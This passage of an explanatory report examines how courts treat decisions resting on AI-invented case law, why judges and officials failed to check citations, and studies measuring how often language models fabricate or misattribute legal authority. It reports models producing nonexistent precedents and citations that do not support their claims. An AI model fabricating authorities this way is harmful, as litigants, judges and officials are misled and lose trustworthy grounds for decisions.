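Looking up the names and numbers would therefore have exposed four of the six. For *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank*, someone had to open the judgment and look for the paragraph. Dhankar considers this kind of invention nearly impossible to detect without reading the whole judgment, because the reader has to confirm that something is absent. But when the text is available electronically, a search for a few distinctive words may be enough. In any case, three citations that led nowhere should have prompted a closer look at the other three.

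The bank filed an affidavit stating that its lawyers had not cited the six decisions and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank had an interest in saying so, and it had direct knowledge only of what its own lawyers had submitted. The justices reported the affidavit without deciding whether it was true. They then wrote that courts trust lawyers to cite real precedents and that verifying every one would be a hardship. If the affidavit is right, that reasoning does not explain this case, because no lawyer supplied the citations. The justices also ordered the Bar Council to set up a committee and prescribe discipline for lawyers who submit invented precedents, but ordered nothing comparable for tribunal members.

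The justices cancelled both rulings and returned the bank's application to the first tribunal to decide, preferably within two weeks. Until then the parties had to leave things as they were. The justices expressed no opinion on whether the guarantee was still valid.

#### "An iota"

Under the rule they laid down, a decision that relies on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", and courts must cancel it "even if an iota of fake or hallucinated material enters the decision-making process". This applies whether the material had a direct or indirect bearing on the decision. The judgment does not mention Tilhari's ruling, but the two tests are incompatible, because Tilhari would uphold an order with four invented judgments if the law in it was right.

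The justices compared invented precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, because nobody notices the danger until the damage is done. They did not object to AI in general, and described an English law firm run on AI that the regulator approved in 2025 and that has since won a case over an unpaid fee. According to the regulator's notice, which they quoted, the firm's system cannot propose case law because the risk that it will invent cases is high.

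*Supreme Court*, a summary by the legal publisher SCC Online, describes such decisions as "void in law". Strictly, a void decision is a nullity, which the law treats as if nobody had ever made it. The losing party could ignore it without appealing, or challenge it years later. Narasimha and Aradhe used the language of nullity, but they also wrote that courts must set such decisions aside, which would be unnecessary if the decisions had no effect. In practice, the person affected probably still has to go to court, but once there does not have to prove that the invented material changed the outcome.

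Two later cases show how the rule works against government officials. In September, *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026) applied it to the customs official who had imposed the diamond penalty, although the July ruling had concerned tribunals. A customs commissioner's order against Quanta Logistics, made on 11 August 2026, cited two Supreme Court judgments that the company could not find in any database. The company asked for copies, but the department did not provide them. *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* (Joshi) reported on 7 November that the company had relied on the *Gadiya* ruling and that the department had agreed to withdraw the order and reconsider the matter.

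### The case for each answer

The *Quanta* case shows the main advantage of the Indian rule. The company only had to show that two judgments did not exist. It did not have to guess how the commissioner would have decided without them, and the department had little left to argue. This matters most when an official writes the decision alone, because the person affected cannot see how it was reached. The rule can also be defended on principle, because even a person who is bound to lose is entitled to a decision under law that exists.

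James Mixon, a California court attorney, proposes in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (2026) that California's appeal courts automatically reverse any decision that rests on invented authority. The result would be similar to treating the decision as void, except that it would stand until someone appealed. The appellant would not have to show that the error caused any harm. Mixon argues that an appeal court cannot judge the route a trial judge took to a decision if it "cannot trust the map".

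Under California's constitution, an appeal court may set aside a judgment only if the error led to a "miscarriage of justice". Courts make exceptions for a few errors that undermine the whole proceeding, such as a trial before a biased judge. Mixon's proposal would in effect add invented authority to those exceptions.

His title refers to the traditional doctrine he wants to limit. An appeal court normally reviews the result and upholds it if the judge was right for the wrong reasons. Some American lawyers call this the tipsy coachman rule, after a drunk driver who still gets the carriage home. Under the related harmless error rule, the court disregards a mistake that probably did not affect the outcome.

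Tilhari's ruling is a good example of the traditional doctrine. He found real judgments that supported the same point as the invented ones, and the defendants could still challenge the commissioner's report at the trial. Sending the matter back would probably have given them the same order with better citations. The Buckeye Trust, for example, waited 13 months for a new decision and lost again.

Forfeiture, which decided the California dispute over a dog, is justified differently because, besides prompting early objections, it lets people rely on a decision once the time for objecting has passed. American courts also put financial pressure on lawyers to speak up early. McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* describes a court that fined a lawyer for invented citations but refused to award costs to the opponent, partly because the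 opponent's lawyer had not alerted it to the citations.

An earlier article, *Why AI hallucinations prove the legal system works* (Mixon), argued that institutional scepticism eventually catches false cases if lawyers do their duty. Every invention it listed had come to light, though only after clients had paid for appeals based on fiction. But a list of known inventions cannot include the ones nobody caught, so it is weak evidence that the system catches most of them.

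### Whether a reviewer can know what moved the judge

Mixon's argument depends on the kind of question the judge had to answer. In *Gummadi Usha Rani*, the trial judge relied on invented law to decide whether a commissioner's report counts as evidence. That is a question of law, so the High Court could answer it from real sources, and the trial judge's reasoning hardly mattered.

The argument is much stronger when a judge has discretion or has to weigh evidence. In the dog case, nobody can say how much weight the commissioner would have given the former partners' stability without the two false precedents. An appeal court that upholds such a decision because it considers the error harmless is guessing, or exercising the discretion itself without having heard the parties.

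Asking the judge afterwards would not settle whether the invented cases affected the result. A judge may honestly but mistakenly believe that the result would have been the same without them, especially after defending it in writing. The cases may also have had no influence, if the judge had already decided and then asked a model for supporting authority. An appeal court usually cannot tell from the ruling whether the citations came before or after the decision.

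The Essel case lies somewhere in between. The appeal tribunal gave a reason that did not depend on the six invented cases, the clause in the guarantee, but this does not show that the citations were harmless. The clause, as the Supreme Court quotes it, covers absorption and amalgamation but does not mention a demerger, which was part of the director's argument, so a court would have had to find out how real law treats a guarantee after a demerger. The Supreme Court could have done this itself, as Tilhari did for the commissioner's report, and perhaps have spared the parties another round of litigation.

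A search for real law can also show that the error was not harmless. In the KMG Wires tax case, according to the company's lawyer, real High Court decisions had held the opposite of what the officer cited. The traditional doctrine protects a taxpayer in this position only if the reviewing court does its own research. If the court merely finds the official's reasoning plausible, it is still relying on the invented law.

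### Delay and tactical challenges

The Indian rule makes it quick to cancel a decision, but the parties then have to start again. The *Quanta* order was cancelled within three months. In the Essel case, 22 months passed between the first ruling and its cancellation, and the bank's application then went back to the beginning. If Tilhari's ruling had stood, the Vijayawada trial could have gone ahead in January 2026 with the commissioner's report in evidence. The Supreme Court's temporary order stopped the trial court from using the report, in a lawsuit already more than six years old.

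This delay affects the two sides differently. A company resisting a creditor, or an importer that owes a penalty, may gain from every month without a valid decision, so it has a reason to search a long ruling for one bad citation, even on a minor point. Under the "iota" rule, finding one could help it more than a good argument on the merits.

The rule may also give parties a reason to stay silent. A party that notices an invented case before the judge rules can wait and have the decision cancelled only if it loses. Forfeiture removes this incentive. Narasimha and Aradhe did not say whether someone who knowingly kept silent about an invented precedent could still benefit from their rule.

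However, forfeiture makes little sense when the citations first appear in the ruling itself, as they did in Vijayawada and apparently in the Essel case, because nobody could have objected earlier. A court could require the losing party to raise the problem in the first appeal, but even that would have been hard on the Essel director. The Supreme Court's account of the first appeal mentions only the arguments about the restructuring and the 2017 letter. Under a strict version of the rule, the appeal tribunal's ruling would have stood despite its six false citations.

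It is also unclear how small an "iota" can be. In the *State Bank* example, the tribunal cited a real judgment under the wrong name, which could have passed for a clerical error without the invented paragraph. In *Gadiya*, Datta also counted real cases that did not support the customs official's point, and attributed the mismatch to AI. Officials have always misread cases, and if every misused authority made a decision worthless, few long decisions would be safe. Courts will probably have to limit the rule to invented authority.

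Citing invented law to a court may not invalidate a decision that rests on real law. *Citing Fabricated Judgments May Be Professional Misconduct* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports a November 2026 ruling by the Allahabad High Court in litigation over the Krishna Janmabhoomi, a disputed religious site in Mathura. Someone had cited fabricated Supreme Court judgments to the court. The court held that its earlier order was still valid because it rested on provisions of the Code of Civil Procedure, not on the fabricated judgments.

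This limit is sensible because without it, a party could put a false case into its own brief and later use that case to attack the ruling. But it brings back the question of influence that the "iota" rule was meant to avoid, because the court has to decide what the earlier order was based on. That is easy if the order never mentions the false cases, but harder if it repeats them and then adds another reason, as the appeal tribunal did with Essel's guarantee.

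None of these answers works well for every case. Cancelling the decision seems right when invented authority supports a disputed point that involves discretion or evidence. If the point is purely legal, an appeal court can reasonably uphold the result, provided it finds real authority for it and states which citations were false. A party that knew about the false citations and said nothing has a weaker claim, though a court may still need to protect other people from the false rule.

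All of this helps only people who reach a higher court. Dhankar writes that district courts hold more than 85 percent of India's pending cases, and that their decisions are final for most litigants because an appeal costs too much.

### How an invented rule becomes real precedent

Because courts follow earlier decisions, a ruling that relies on an invented case can affect people who had no part in the dispute. In the Essel case, the first tribunal cited six decisions for the view that a guarantee survives a corporate restructuring. The appeal tribunal, whose rulings company tribunals across India normally follow, repeated the six citations and upheld the result. A lawyer in another case could then cite the appeal tribunal's ruling for the same point.

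That new citation would pass both kinds of check, because the appeal tribunal's ruling exists and says what the lawyer cites it for. To find the problem, a reader would also have to look up the decisions that the ruling relied on. If another court followed the ruling without doing so, its own decision might not mention the six original citations, which would make the problem harder to trace. The appeal tribunal's ruling was available to cite for nearly ten months, and nothing in it would have alerted a reader to the problem. There is no evidence that anyone used it in this way.

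AALRR's *A plaintiff, a defendant and a judge walk into an AI trap* describes a "snowballing effect" in the California dog case, where a lawyer treated the court's signed order as proof that a false case was real. That happened within a single lawsuit. If an appeal court adopts an invented rule, the effect can spread to other lawsuits, where the lawyers and judges may never have used AI.

A court can leave a decision in force and still warn later readers that the law it cites is invented. Tilhari upheld the Vijayawada order but wrote that the four judgments it cited do not exist, and he based the rule on real ones. The California court left the dog order in force but exposed the false precedents in a published opinion. The danger is greatest when an appeal court upholds a ruling without checking its citations, because the appeal court's approval gives the invented rule more authority than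 the trial judge could.

A common-law court may decline to follow an earlier decision made *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of binding law. But the court has to know that something is wrong with the earlier decision, and it is unlikely to look for real law on a point that an appeal court seems to have settled.

Even a correction leaves the invented names in circulation. The High Court and the Supreme Court both printed the four Vijayawada citations to say they were false. Someone who searches for one of those names may now find it in a genuine court document, and has to read the document to learn that the case does not exist. The names can also change as people copy them. In Shrivastava's report, parts of two invented names have run together into "Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Lakshmi Devi v. K. Prabha".

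Real rulings can be hard to find. The legal database Indian Kanoon lists Tilhari's 2026 order as *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority*, apparently because the order quotes an English case that involved that regulator. A title search for Gummadi Usha Rani would miss it.

Cancelling a ruling does not automatically repair later decisions that relied on it. If another tribunal had followed the Essel ruling before July 2026, its decision would rest indirectly on the same six citations. The Supreme Court wrote that an indirect bearing is enough, so the losing party in the later case could argue that the decision against it is worthless too. Narasimha and Aradhe did not address later decisions of this kind. The longer an invented rule goes unnoticed, the more decisions a court would have to reopen if it accepted that argument.

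## Why the officials did not check

Every decision described so far went through at least one person who could have found the false material by opening a source. The table shows who missed it and who eventually found it.

| Case | Check that failed | Check that finally worked |
|---|---|---|
| Acre ruling, Brazil | Judge's review of an adviser's draft | Losing side's lawyer |
| Buckeye Trust, India | Second tribunal member's reading | Unclear; the tribunal withdrew its own order |
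| *Shahid*, Georgia | Judge's reading of a proposed order | Shahid, on appeal |
| New Jersey and Mississippi orders | Review in chambers | Losing side's lawyers |
| Suspect's phone, Israel | Police drafter | Suspect's lawyer, before the ruling |
| KMG Wires, Marhabba Overseas and Quanta Logistics, India | Deciding official | The company |
| Gadiya, India | Customs official, then High Court | Gadiya, in the Supreme Court |
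| Faiz Enterprise, India | Tax officer, then internal appeal | The owner, in the High Court |
| Maccabi report, England | Police validation, then advisory group | Outside inquiries |
| *Torres Campos*, California | Both lawyers and the commissioner | Torres's side, a year later |
| *Payne*, Georgia | Payne's lawyer and the trial judge | Supreme Court of Georgia |
| *H. C. v. Contreras*, California | Judge, despite a warning | Mother's lawyer, then the appeal court |
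| Vijayawada order, India | Trial judge | Unclear; it came out in the High Court |
| Essel, India | Tribunal, then appeal tribunal | Director's lawyer, at the second appeal |

In 13 of these 17 cases, the side harmed by the false material, or its lawyer, found it. There is no sign that a supervisor found it first in any of them. Supervisors may still catch a good deal of invented law, because cases become known only when internal checks fail to catch it before a decision goes out.

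Few of the known cases involve judges. The interview study *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025, later updated) cites a tracker that had recorded 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations by April 2026. It lists 16 judges, 509 lawyers and 803 people representing themselves. Any explanation of why officials did not check is therefore based on a small and unusual group.

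### What the officials said

Few of the officials gave a reason. The Brazilian judge blamed workload, while the trial judge in Vijayawada and the tax officer in the Faiz case cited inexperience. The two American federal judges wrote that drafts had gone out before the normal review.

These statements may well be true, but all of them came after someone had found the error, when the official risked discipline or embarrassment. Overwork and inexperience are also easier to admit than carelessness. None of these officials said that a citation had convinced them because it supported a decision they had already made, but people are bad at recognizing their own biases, so they might not have noticed if it had.

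The documents reveal little about motives. The year 1071 in the Vijayawada order and the stray drafting notes in the Buckeye Trust order show that nobody read the final text closely. But officials could have left a source unopened because they trusted the AI, were short of time or simply liked the answer, and the documents would look the same in each case. Experiments and surveys can help to separate these explanations, although most of them involved people in other situations.

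### Automation bias

The obvious explanation is automation bias, which means trusting a machine's output too readily. It fits the Vijayawada judge's account that she believed what she saw on the screen. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), a study of Dutch police officers, notes that researchers have found automation bias in highly automated fields such as aviation and health care.

However, someone who accepts a false answer from a machine might have accepted it from a colleague too, so an experiment has to compare the two. In one experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no automation bias in this experiment or in a second one. If officials behave the same way, the problem is that they accept unverified advice from anyone, and a language model gives them more of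 it.

An experiment in a legal setting found some excessive trust in AI, but less than one might expect from the court cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied lawsuits over consumer debts in Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. The court must still check that the claim meets the legal requirements, for example that the plaintiff sued in time.

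The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the reviews came from students who worked alone, and half from students who also saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and quoted the relevant passage from the case file.

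Students with the assistant were about a quarter faster than students working alone and, on average across the requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The assistant's own accuracy ranged from 87 to 98 percent, depending on the requirement. The students caught most of its mistakes. In a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students working alone had judged correctly, which is the kind of harm automation bias would cause.

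The conditions of the trial favoured checking. The software searched the case file for every quotation and discarded any it could not find, so a student could compare the recommendation with a real passage on the same screen. A judge who gets a case name from ChatGPT has to search for it in a database. The students also had to decide on each requirement separately. The trial therefore shows that people can catch a model's errors when checking is quick and part of the task, but the officials in the table did not work under those conditions.

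Automation bias also cannot explain why readers did not check documents when they did not know that anyone had used AI. The proposed orders that the Georgia judges signed looked to them like a lawyer's work, and the intern in New Jersey had told nobody about using ChatGPT. At most, the bias can explain why the person using the tool believed its output.

### The persuasive look of a citation

A citation may reassure people who never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this with 303 people recruited online. Each participant used a website to ask ten questions of their own choice, which ChatGPT answered in no more than three sentences. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address under the mouse. Some participants got relevant links, and others got links taken at random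 from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so one citation raised trust almost as much as five. Participants looked at a citation for only 193 (9.8 percent) of the 1,976 answers that had any.

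The researchers also report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weaker. In their statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so an answer with random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than one with no citation. When participants had looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without a citation. An irrelevant citation seems to raise trust mainly among people who do not look at it. Even participants who discovered an irrelevant citation did not trust the next answers significantly less.

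The participants were lay people asking whatever came to mind, and nothing depended on the answers. A judge has a duty to get the law right and knows how to look it up, which should make judges more likely to check. But the participants only had to move a mouse to check, and more than nine times out of ten they did not. Judges have also spent their careers reading citations that were nearly always real, so a well-formed reference may reassure them more than a small citation number reassured the participants. The rise in trust was modest, and the low rate of checking is probably more worrying for courts.

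For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. One judge described a law clerk who uses only AI that cites its sources and treats it "like an eager 1st year law grad". This is a good rule if the clerk opens the sources, but trusting an answer just because it cites them is dangerous.

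### Trust that someone earlier had checked

A chain of several readers looks safe because an error gets through only if all of them miss it. If four people check citations in turn, and each independently misses 20 percent of the false ones, 0.16 percent of the false citations (0.2⁴) would get past all four.

Now suppose that the last three accept whatever the first has passed. Then 20 percent get through, or 2,000 of the 10,000. The document still has four names on it, but the error rate is 125 times higher than it would be if all four had checked independently.

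Real readers probably fall in between. If each of the last three readers looks for the source with probability q and otherwise trusts the first reader, the share that gets through is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8q)³.

| What the last three readers do | False citations that get through |
|---|---|
| Always look for themselves | 0.16% |
| Look half the time | 4.3% |
| Look one time in ten | 15.6% |
| Never look | 20% |

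These figures are illustrative because nobody knows the true miss rates. Even the lowest is optimistic, because some errors, such as an invented paragraph in a real judgment, are hard for every reader to notice. The last row also assumes that the first reader checked. If the drafter took the citation from a chatbot and did not look it up, and the others relied on the drafter, every false citation gets through.

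The calculation also shows that one reader who checks independently is more useful than several who trust each other. If just one of the last three always looks up the source, the share falls from 20 percent to 4 percent. The opposing lawyer is often the one who looks it up, which helps to explain why the losing side appears so often in the right-hand column of the first table.

The cases are good evidence that people rely on earlier readers. The lawyer Bonar said as much in the dog dispute, and the Supreme Court of India said in the Essel case that courts trust lawyers to cite real precedents. A footnote in the same judgment describes an English example from 2026. A junior lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons accepted a statutory quotation invented by the firm's own AI program, and the supervising partners did not notice. The High Court in London questioned the quotation.

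A judge may not know who or what produced the research they receive. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, two judges said they did not know whether or how their staff used AI. Another said, "I don't use any AI tools", but added that a spouse does and passes on the research. Of the judges surveyed, 24.1 percent had no official policy on AI in their chambers.

Judges also trust legal publishers. More of them had used the AI research tools in Westlaw (38.4 percent) than ChatGPT (28.6 percent), and one wanted to use AI on Westlaw or its rival Lexis "because I can trust them to find real cases". Searching a real database gives some protection against invented cases, but Cheong and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the two companies' AI tools gave incorrect information 17 to 34 percent of the time, so judges still have to read the cases themselves.

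The explanation that officials relied on earlier readers to check the citations best fits the proposed orders and the failed appeals. It explains less about the Indian tax and customs officers, who apparently found the citations themselves and so had no earlier reader to rely on, unless they thought of the AI tool as one.

### Workload

An official who is short of time has a reason both to use a chatbot and to skip the check. The Los Angeles court shows how little time some reviews get. According to Worledge and colleagues, it sends up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases to its staff each year. Its attorneys have to verify more than a dozen requirements in each case, in files that average about 55 pages. They spend an average of four minutes on a case, which is less than 20 seconds for each requirement.

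The researchers took a random sample of 92 requests and found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, such as a claim filed too late. The court had granted all 92. In the trial, students working without AI rejected 73 percent of the requests with such defects. The students had more time than the court, but they also had a checklist and recent training, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from time alone. It is also based on a small number of serious defects.

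These were ordinary errors in evidence and procedure and did not involve invented law. The situation still resembles a tax office's, because only 6 percent of the defendants respond, so the official usually works without an opponent. The research assistants who built the study's answer key took about 14 minutes per case. At that pace, 30,000 requests would take about 7,000 hours a year instead of 2,000.

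Workload also weakens the checks made by opposing lawyers. Some public defenders in Louisiana, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, have had as many as 1,000 clients. One private lawyer whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed takes such cases but cannot afford Westlaw, and relies on a free database that comes with state bar membership.

Being busy does not always stop a judge from checking, though. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) quotes Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, who called her court's docket one of the busiest in the country and wrote that the court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". She still penalised a lawyer whose brief contained only one real case, which the opponent had supplied.

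Lack of time also does not explain which citations went unchecked. A sensible official with only ten minutes would check the authority that decides the case, or the citations in the decision with the most at stake. Yet the KMG and Gadiya orders cited invented rulings even though they involved large sums.

Faster tools will not necessarily leave more time for checking. *Courts of Tomorrow*, by Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann, describes an experiment with 1,559 Pakistani trial judges in 118 courts. The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. The first got an AI assistant and training in its use, the second got the same assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. The assistant, JudgeGPT, searches 128,292 court rulings and 943 laws and answers with citations, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear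 massive backlogs*. The first group had six 90-minute lectures on using it.

The trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases per district each year. This greatly benefits people waiting for a decision, but someone also has to check the citations in the additional rulings. The number of resolved cases does not show how often the judges opened the rulings JudgeGPT cited. If courts use all the time they save to decide more cases, they will have no more time to check citations than before.

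### An answer that suited the decision

People examine a claim less carefully when it supports what they already think. *'Just like I thought'* tested this with a realistic mock system that advised Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when they matched their professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect the officers' trust. The study concludes that officers do not trust AI blindly.

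This is some of the most relevant evidence because the participants were real officials doing something close to their own work. An officer's judgement can protect against the machine's errors when the officer's instinct is right, but not when both are wrong in the same direction, as with the West Midlands force's view of Maccabi's supporters.

The second experiment on teachers found a similar pattern. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

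Judges are also prone to such effects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists studies of confirmation bias in jurors and professional judges. It also lists studies of anchoring, in which the first number or suggestion people see pulls their later judgement towards it. A proposed order could act as an anchor because the judge starts with one side's finished reasons, but those studies did not test proposed orders.

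In the court cases, bias is hard to separate from the way people use the tool. An official who has decided to impose a tax asks the model for authority that supports the tax, and the model supplies it, so the result will always suit the official, even an open-minded one. Showing bias would require evidence that officials look up the citations they dislike and accept the ones they like without checking. An experiment could give judges invented cases for and against their preferred result and count how many of each they look up.

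The Fresno ruling comes closest to such evidence, but the judge may never have read the losing side's warning. If she didn't, she was careless towards both sides.

### Not knowing that models invent law

Of the excuses for not checking, ignorance has lost the most credibility. In 2023 a judge could plausibly have thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. By the end of 2025, courts around the world had written an estimated 712 decisions about made-up content, about 90 percent of them that year, according to Bloomberg Government. It notes that lawyers can now claim less plausibly that they did not know.

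News of this kind spreads unevenly. In the American survey, 45.5 percent of the judges said that their court administration had not offered them training on AI, and another 15.7 percent were not sure whether it had. Many of them knew about the problem anyway. One called citing invented law "a terminable offense". Another judge's law clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the tool's version were fake.

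The survey is a poor guide to what officials elsewhere know. Only 22 percent of the judges replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. It also took place less than two months after the Senate inquiry into the two federal orders. Some answers were inconsistent, as 15 judges who said they did not use AI in their work had earlier reported using some AI tool at least rarely. A probationary tax officer in Surat could easily have heard much less about invented cases than these judges, so his explanation is believable.

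People may learn more from personal experience than from general warnings. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often. But the checking may have come first, since students who check more will find more fabrications. People also tend to overstate how carefully they work. The researchers call for the same kind of study with practising lawyers and judicial officers.

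Knowing about the risk does not make everyone check. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 American filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown from year to year despite publicity and court sanctions. Warnings may still help, since more people now use AI and each user may have become more careful.

An official can also know that AI models invent cases and still not suspect the case they are reading. Judge Scott may have heard of the *Shahid* decision before she signed the order against Hannah Payne, but that would have helped only if she had thought of it while reading a prosecutor's draft that did not mention AI. One public defender told Cheong and colleagues that many courses on AI are unhelpful because they focus on the pitfalls instead of teaching practices lawyers can use. Officials who have only heard the warning may not know when to search for a case or what to do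 if they cannot find it.

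## Whether newer models invent less law, 2024 to 2026

Tests since 2024 suggest that the best models now invent law much less often than the chatbots of 2023 did. But the one study that followed a series of models over time found that the improvement had partly reversed, and models still often cite real law for points it does not support.

### The first measurements

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked chatbots questions about American federal court cases, such as which court had decided a case or what it had held. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the error rates as 58 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 88 percent for Meta's Llama 2. These rates include wrong answers about real cases, so they are not the share of cited cases that the models invented.

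To test a model on what a case had held, the researchers compared two of its answers and counted a contradiction as an error. This misses errors when both answers are wrong in the same way. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 answers about holdings by hand in Westlaw and could confirm only 42 as correct.

Legal publishers hoped that retrieval would solve the problem, and some advertised their tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) and found error rates of 17 to 33 percent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes the errors they counted as answers that were incorrect or "misgrounded". A misgrounded answer cites a source that does not support it, so an answer could count as an error even if the tool invented nothing.

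According to Cheong and colleagues, GPT-4 gave incorrect information 43 percent of the time in the same research, so the commercial tools did better than a general chatbot. GPT-4's rate was 58 percent in the earlier study, but that study used different questions and scoring, so the difference is not evidence of progress.

### Eight versions of ChatGPT

The best evidence about change over time is the Princeton study of June 2026, in which Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each had been the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, which many people without a lawyer use.

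The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and the number belonged to different cases. They did not check whether a real case supported the point it was cited for, so the total share of bad citations must be higher.

About 25 percent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with GPT-4o in mid-2024 and rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

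A reader of a legal document needs to know how likely it is to contain at least one false citation. If each citation is false with probability p, independently of the others, that likelihood is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for a document with n citations.

| Model | False citations | At least one in 10 citations | At least one in 20 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | 94% | More than 99% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 12% | 22% |
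| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 49% | 74% |

Ten citations per document is a realistic number. If each model answered each prompt once, the study produced 736 documents with an average of about 11 citations each. Newer models put more citations into each document than older ones, so errors per document fall less than the error rate does.

The assumption that errors are independent matters more. A model that knows little about a subject may get several citations wrong in one document and none in the next. If the ten citations in each document were either all false or all sound, only 6.57 percent of GPT-5.1's documents would contain a false one. If no document contained more than one false citation, 65.7 percent would contain one. The 49 percent is a reasonable estimate between these limits, and it applies only to documents that nobody has checked.

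It is unclear why the rate went up again. The obscurity of the cited cases cannot alone explain why GPT-5.1 did worse, although obscure cases are harder for a model to recall and newer models cite more of them than GPT-3.5 did. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other decisions. A GPT-4o model had the lowest median number of citations, 105, yet the GPT-4o models of mid-2024 had the lowest error rate.

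Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with later models. Demir writes that the problem is not fading with newer models, but cites the Princeton study for this, which tested a model from late 2025. OpenAI has released several more models since then.

### Tests on statutes and in other countries

Newer models have also been tested on other kinds of law. *NitiBench+*, the Thai test from November 2026 in which the best models almost never cited a non-existent provision, included GPT-6.1, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. It also graded answers to 500 questions from court cases on a scale from 0 to 10. Answering from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.49, and Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 1.17.

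A model's size and quality evidently matter more than its release date. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.19 from memory, slightly less than the version it replaced, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 3.79, against 3.92 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most models answered each question only once, so differences this small may be due to chance, but they give no sign that each new release is better at recalling law. General intelligence tests also help little in choosing among the strongest models. Among the top eight models on one general index, rank on that index was almost unrelated to rank on Thai law (a correlation of 0.19).

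Models are also better at citing provisions that exist than at citing the right ones. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues put 1,042 questions to 15 models without internet access. Of the rules the models cited, 53.2 percent were correct, 45.2 percent existed but were the wrong rule, and only 1.6 percent did not exist. Checking only whether each rule existed would therefore have caught about one in 30 of the bad citations.

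The best Colombian model answered 90.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the factual correctness of its written answers. Models whose answers seemed more relevant to the question tended to be less correct, so an official who judges answers by their relevance could easily pick a wrong one.

*Place Matters* (2025) found the same pattern in questions about everyday legal problems in several places, including Los Angeles. The models named a law that did not exist in only 0.5 percent of answers. But the overall error rate ranged from 44 percent for employment to 65 percent for housing, because the models cited non-existent sections of real laws or described the law incorrectly.

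Models seem to make many more errors with court decisions than with statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their exam answers and found error rates of 14.8 percent for laws and 66.9 percent for precedents. Quotations that contradicted their source counted as errors, so not every error was an invention. The models tested included o3, which OpenAI released in 2025.

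This is probably because most decisions are seldom cited, whereas lawyers and courts constantly repeat the important sections of statutes. Most of the officials in the known cases cited invented precedents rather than statutes, so the low rates from Thailand and Colombia are less reassuring than they look. None of these tests covered Indian case law, which the Indian tax officers and tribunals needed.

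There is little or no evidence for many legal systems. Manrique and colleagues cite a review of 41 legal tests published since 2018, of which only six came from Latin America, all Brazilian. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a test on Saudi data protection law, reports no known earlier measurement of invented citations to legislation in Arabic.

### Why the totals cannot be compared

Most of the decline in these results, from 88 percent in 2024 to 1.6 percent in 2026, comes from changes in what the researchers counted.

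| Study | What they counted | What made it an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | Answers about American cases | A false answer | 58–88% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Answers from legal research tools | A false answer, or a source that does not support it | 17–33% |
| Liu and colleagues | Citations in drafted documents | No such case, or name and number do not match | 1.23% to about 25% |
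| *Place Matters* | Answers about local law | Wrong law, section or summary | 44–65% |
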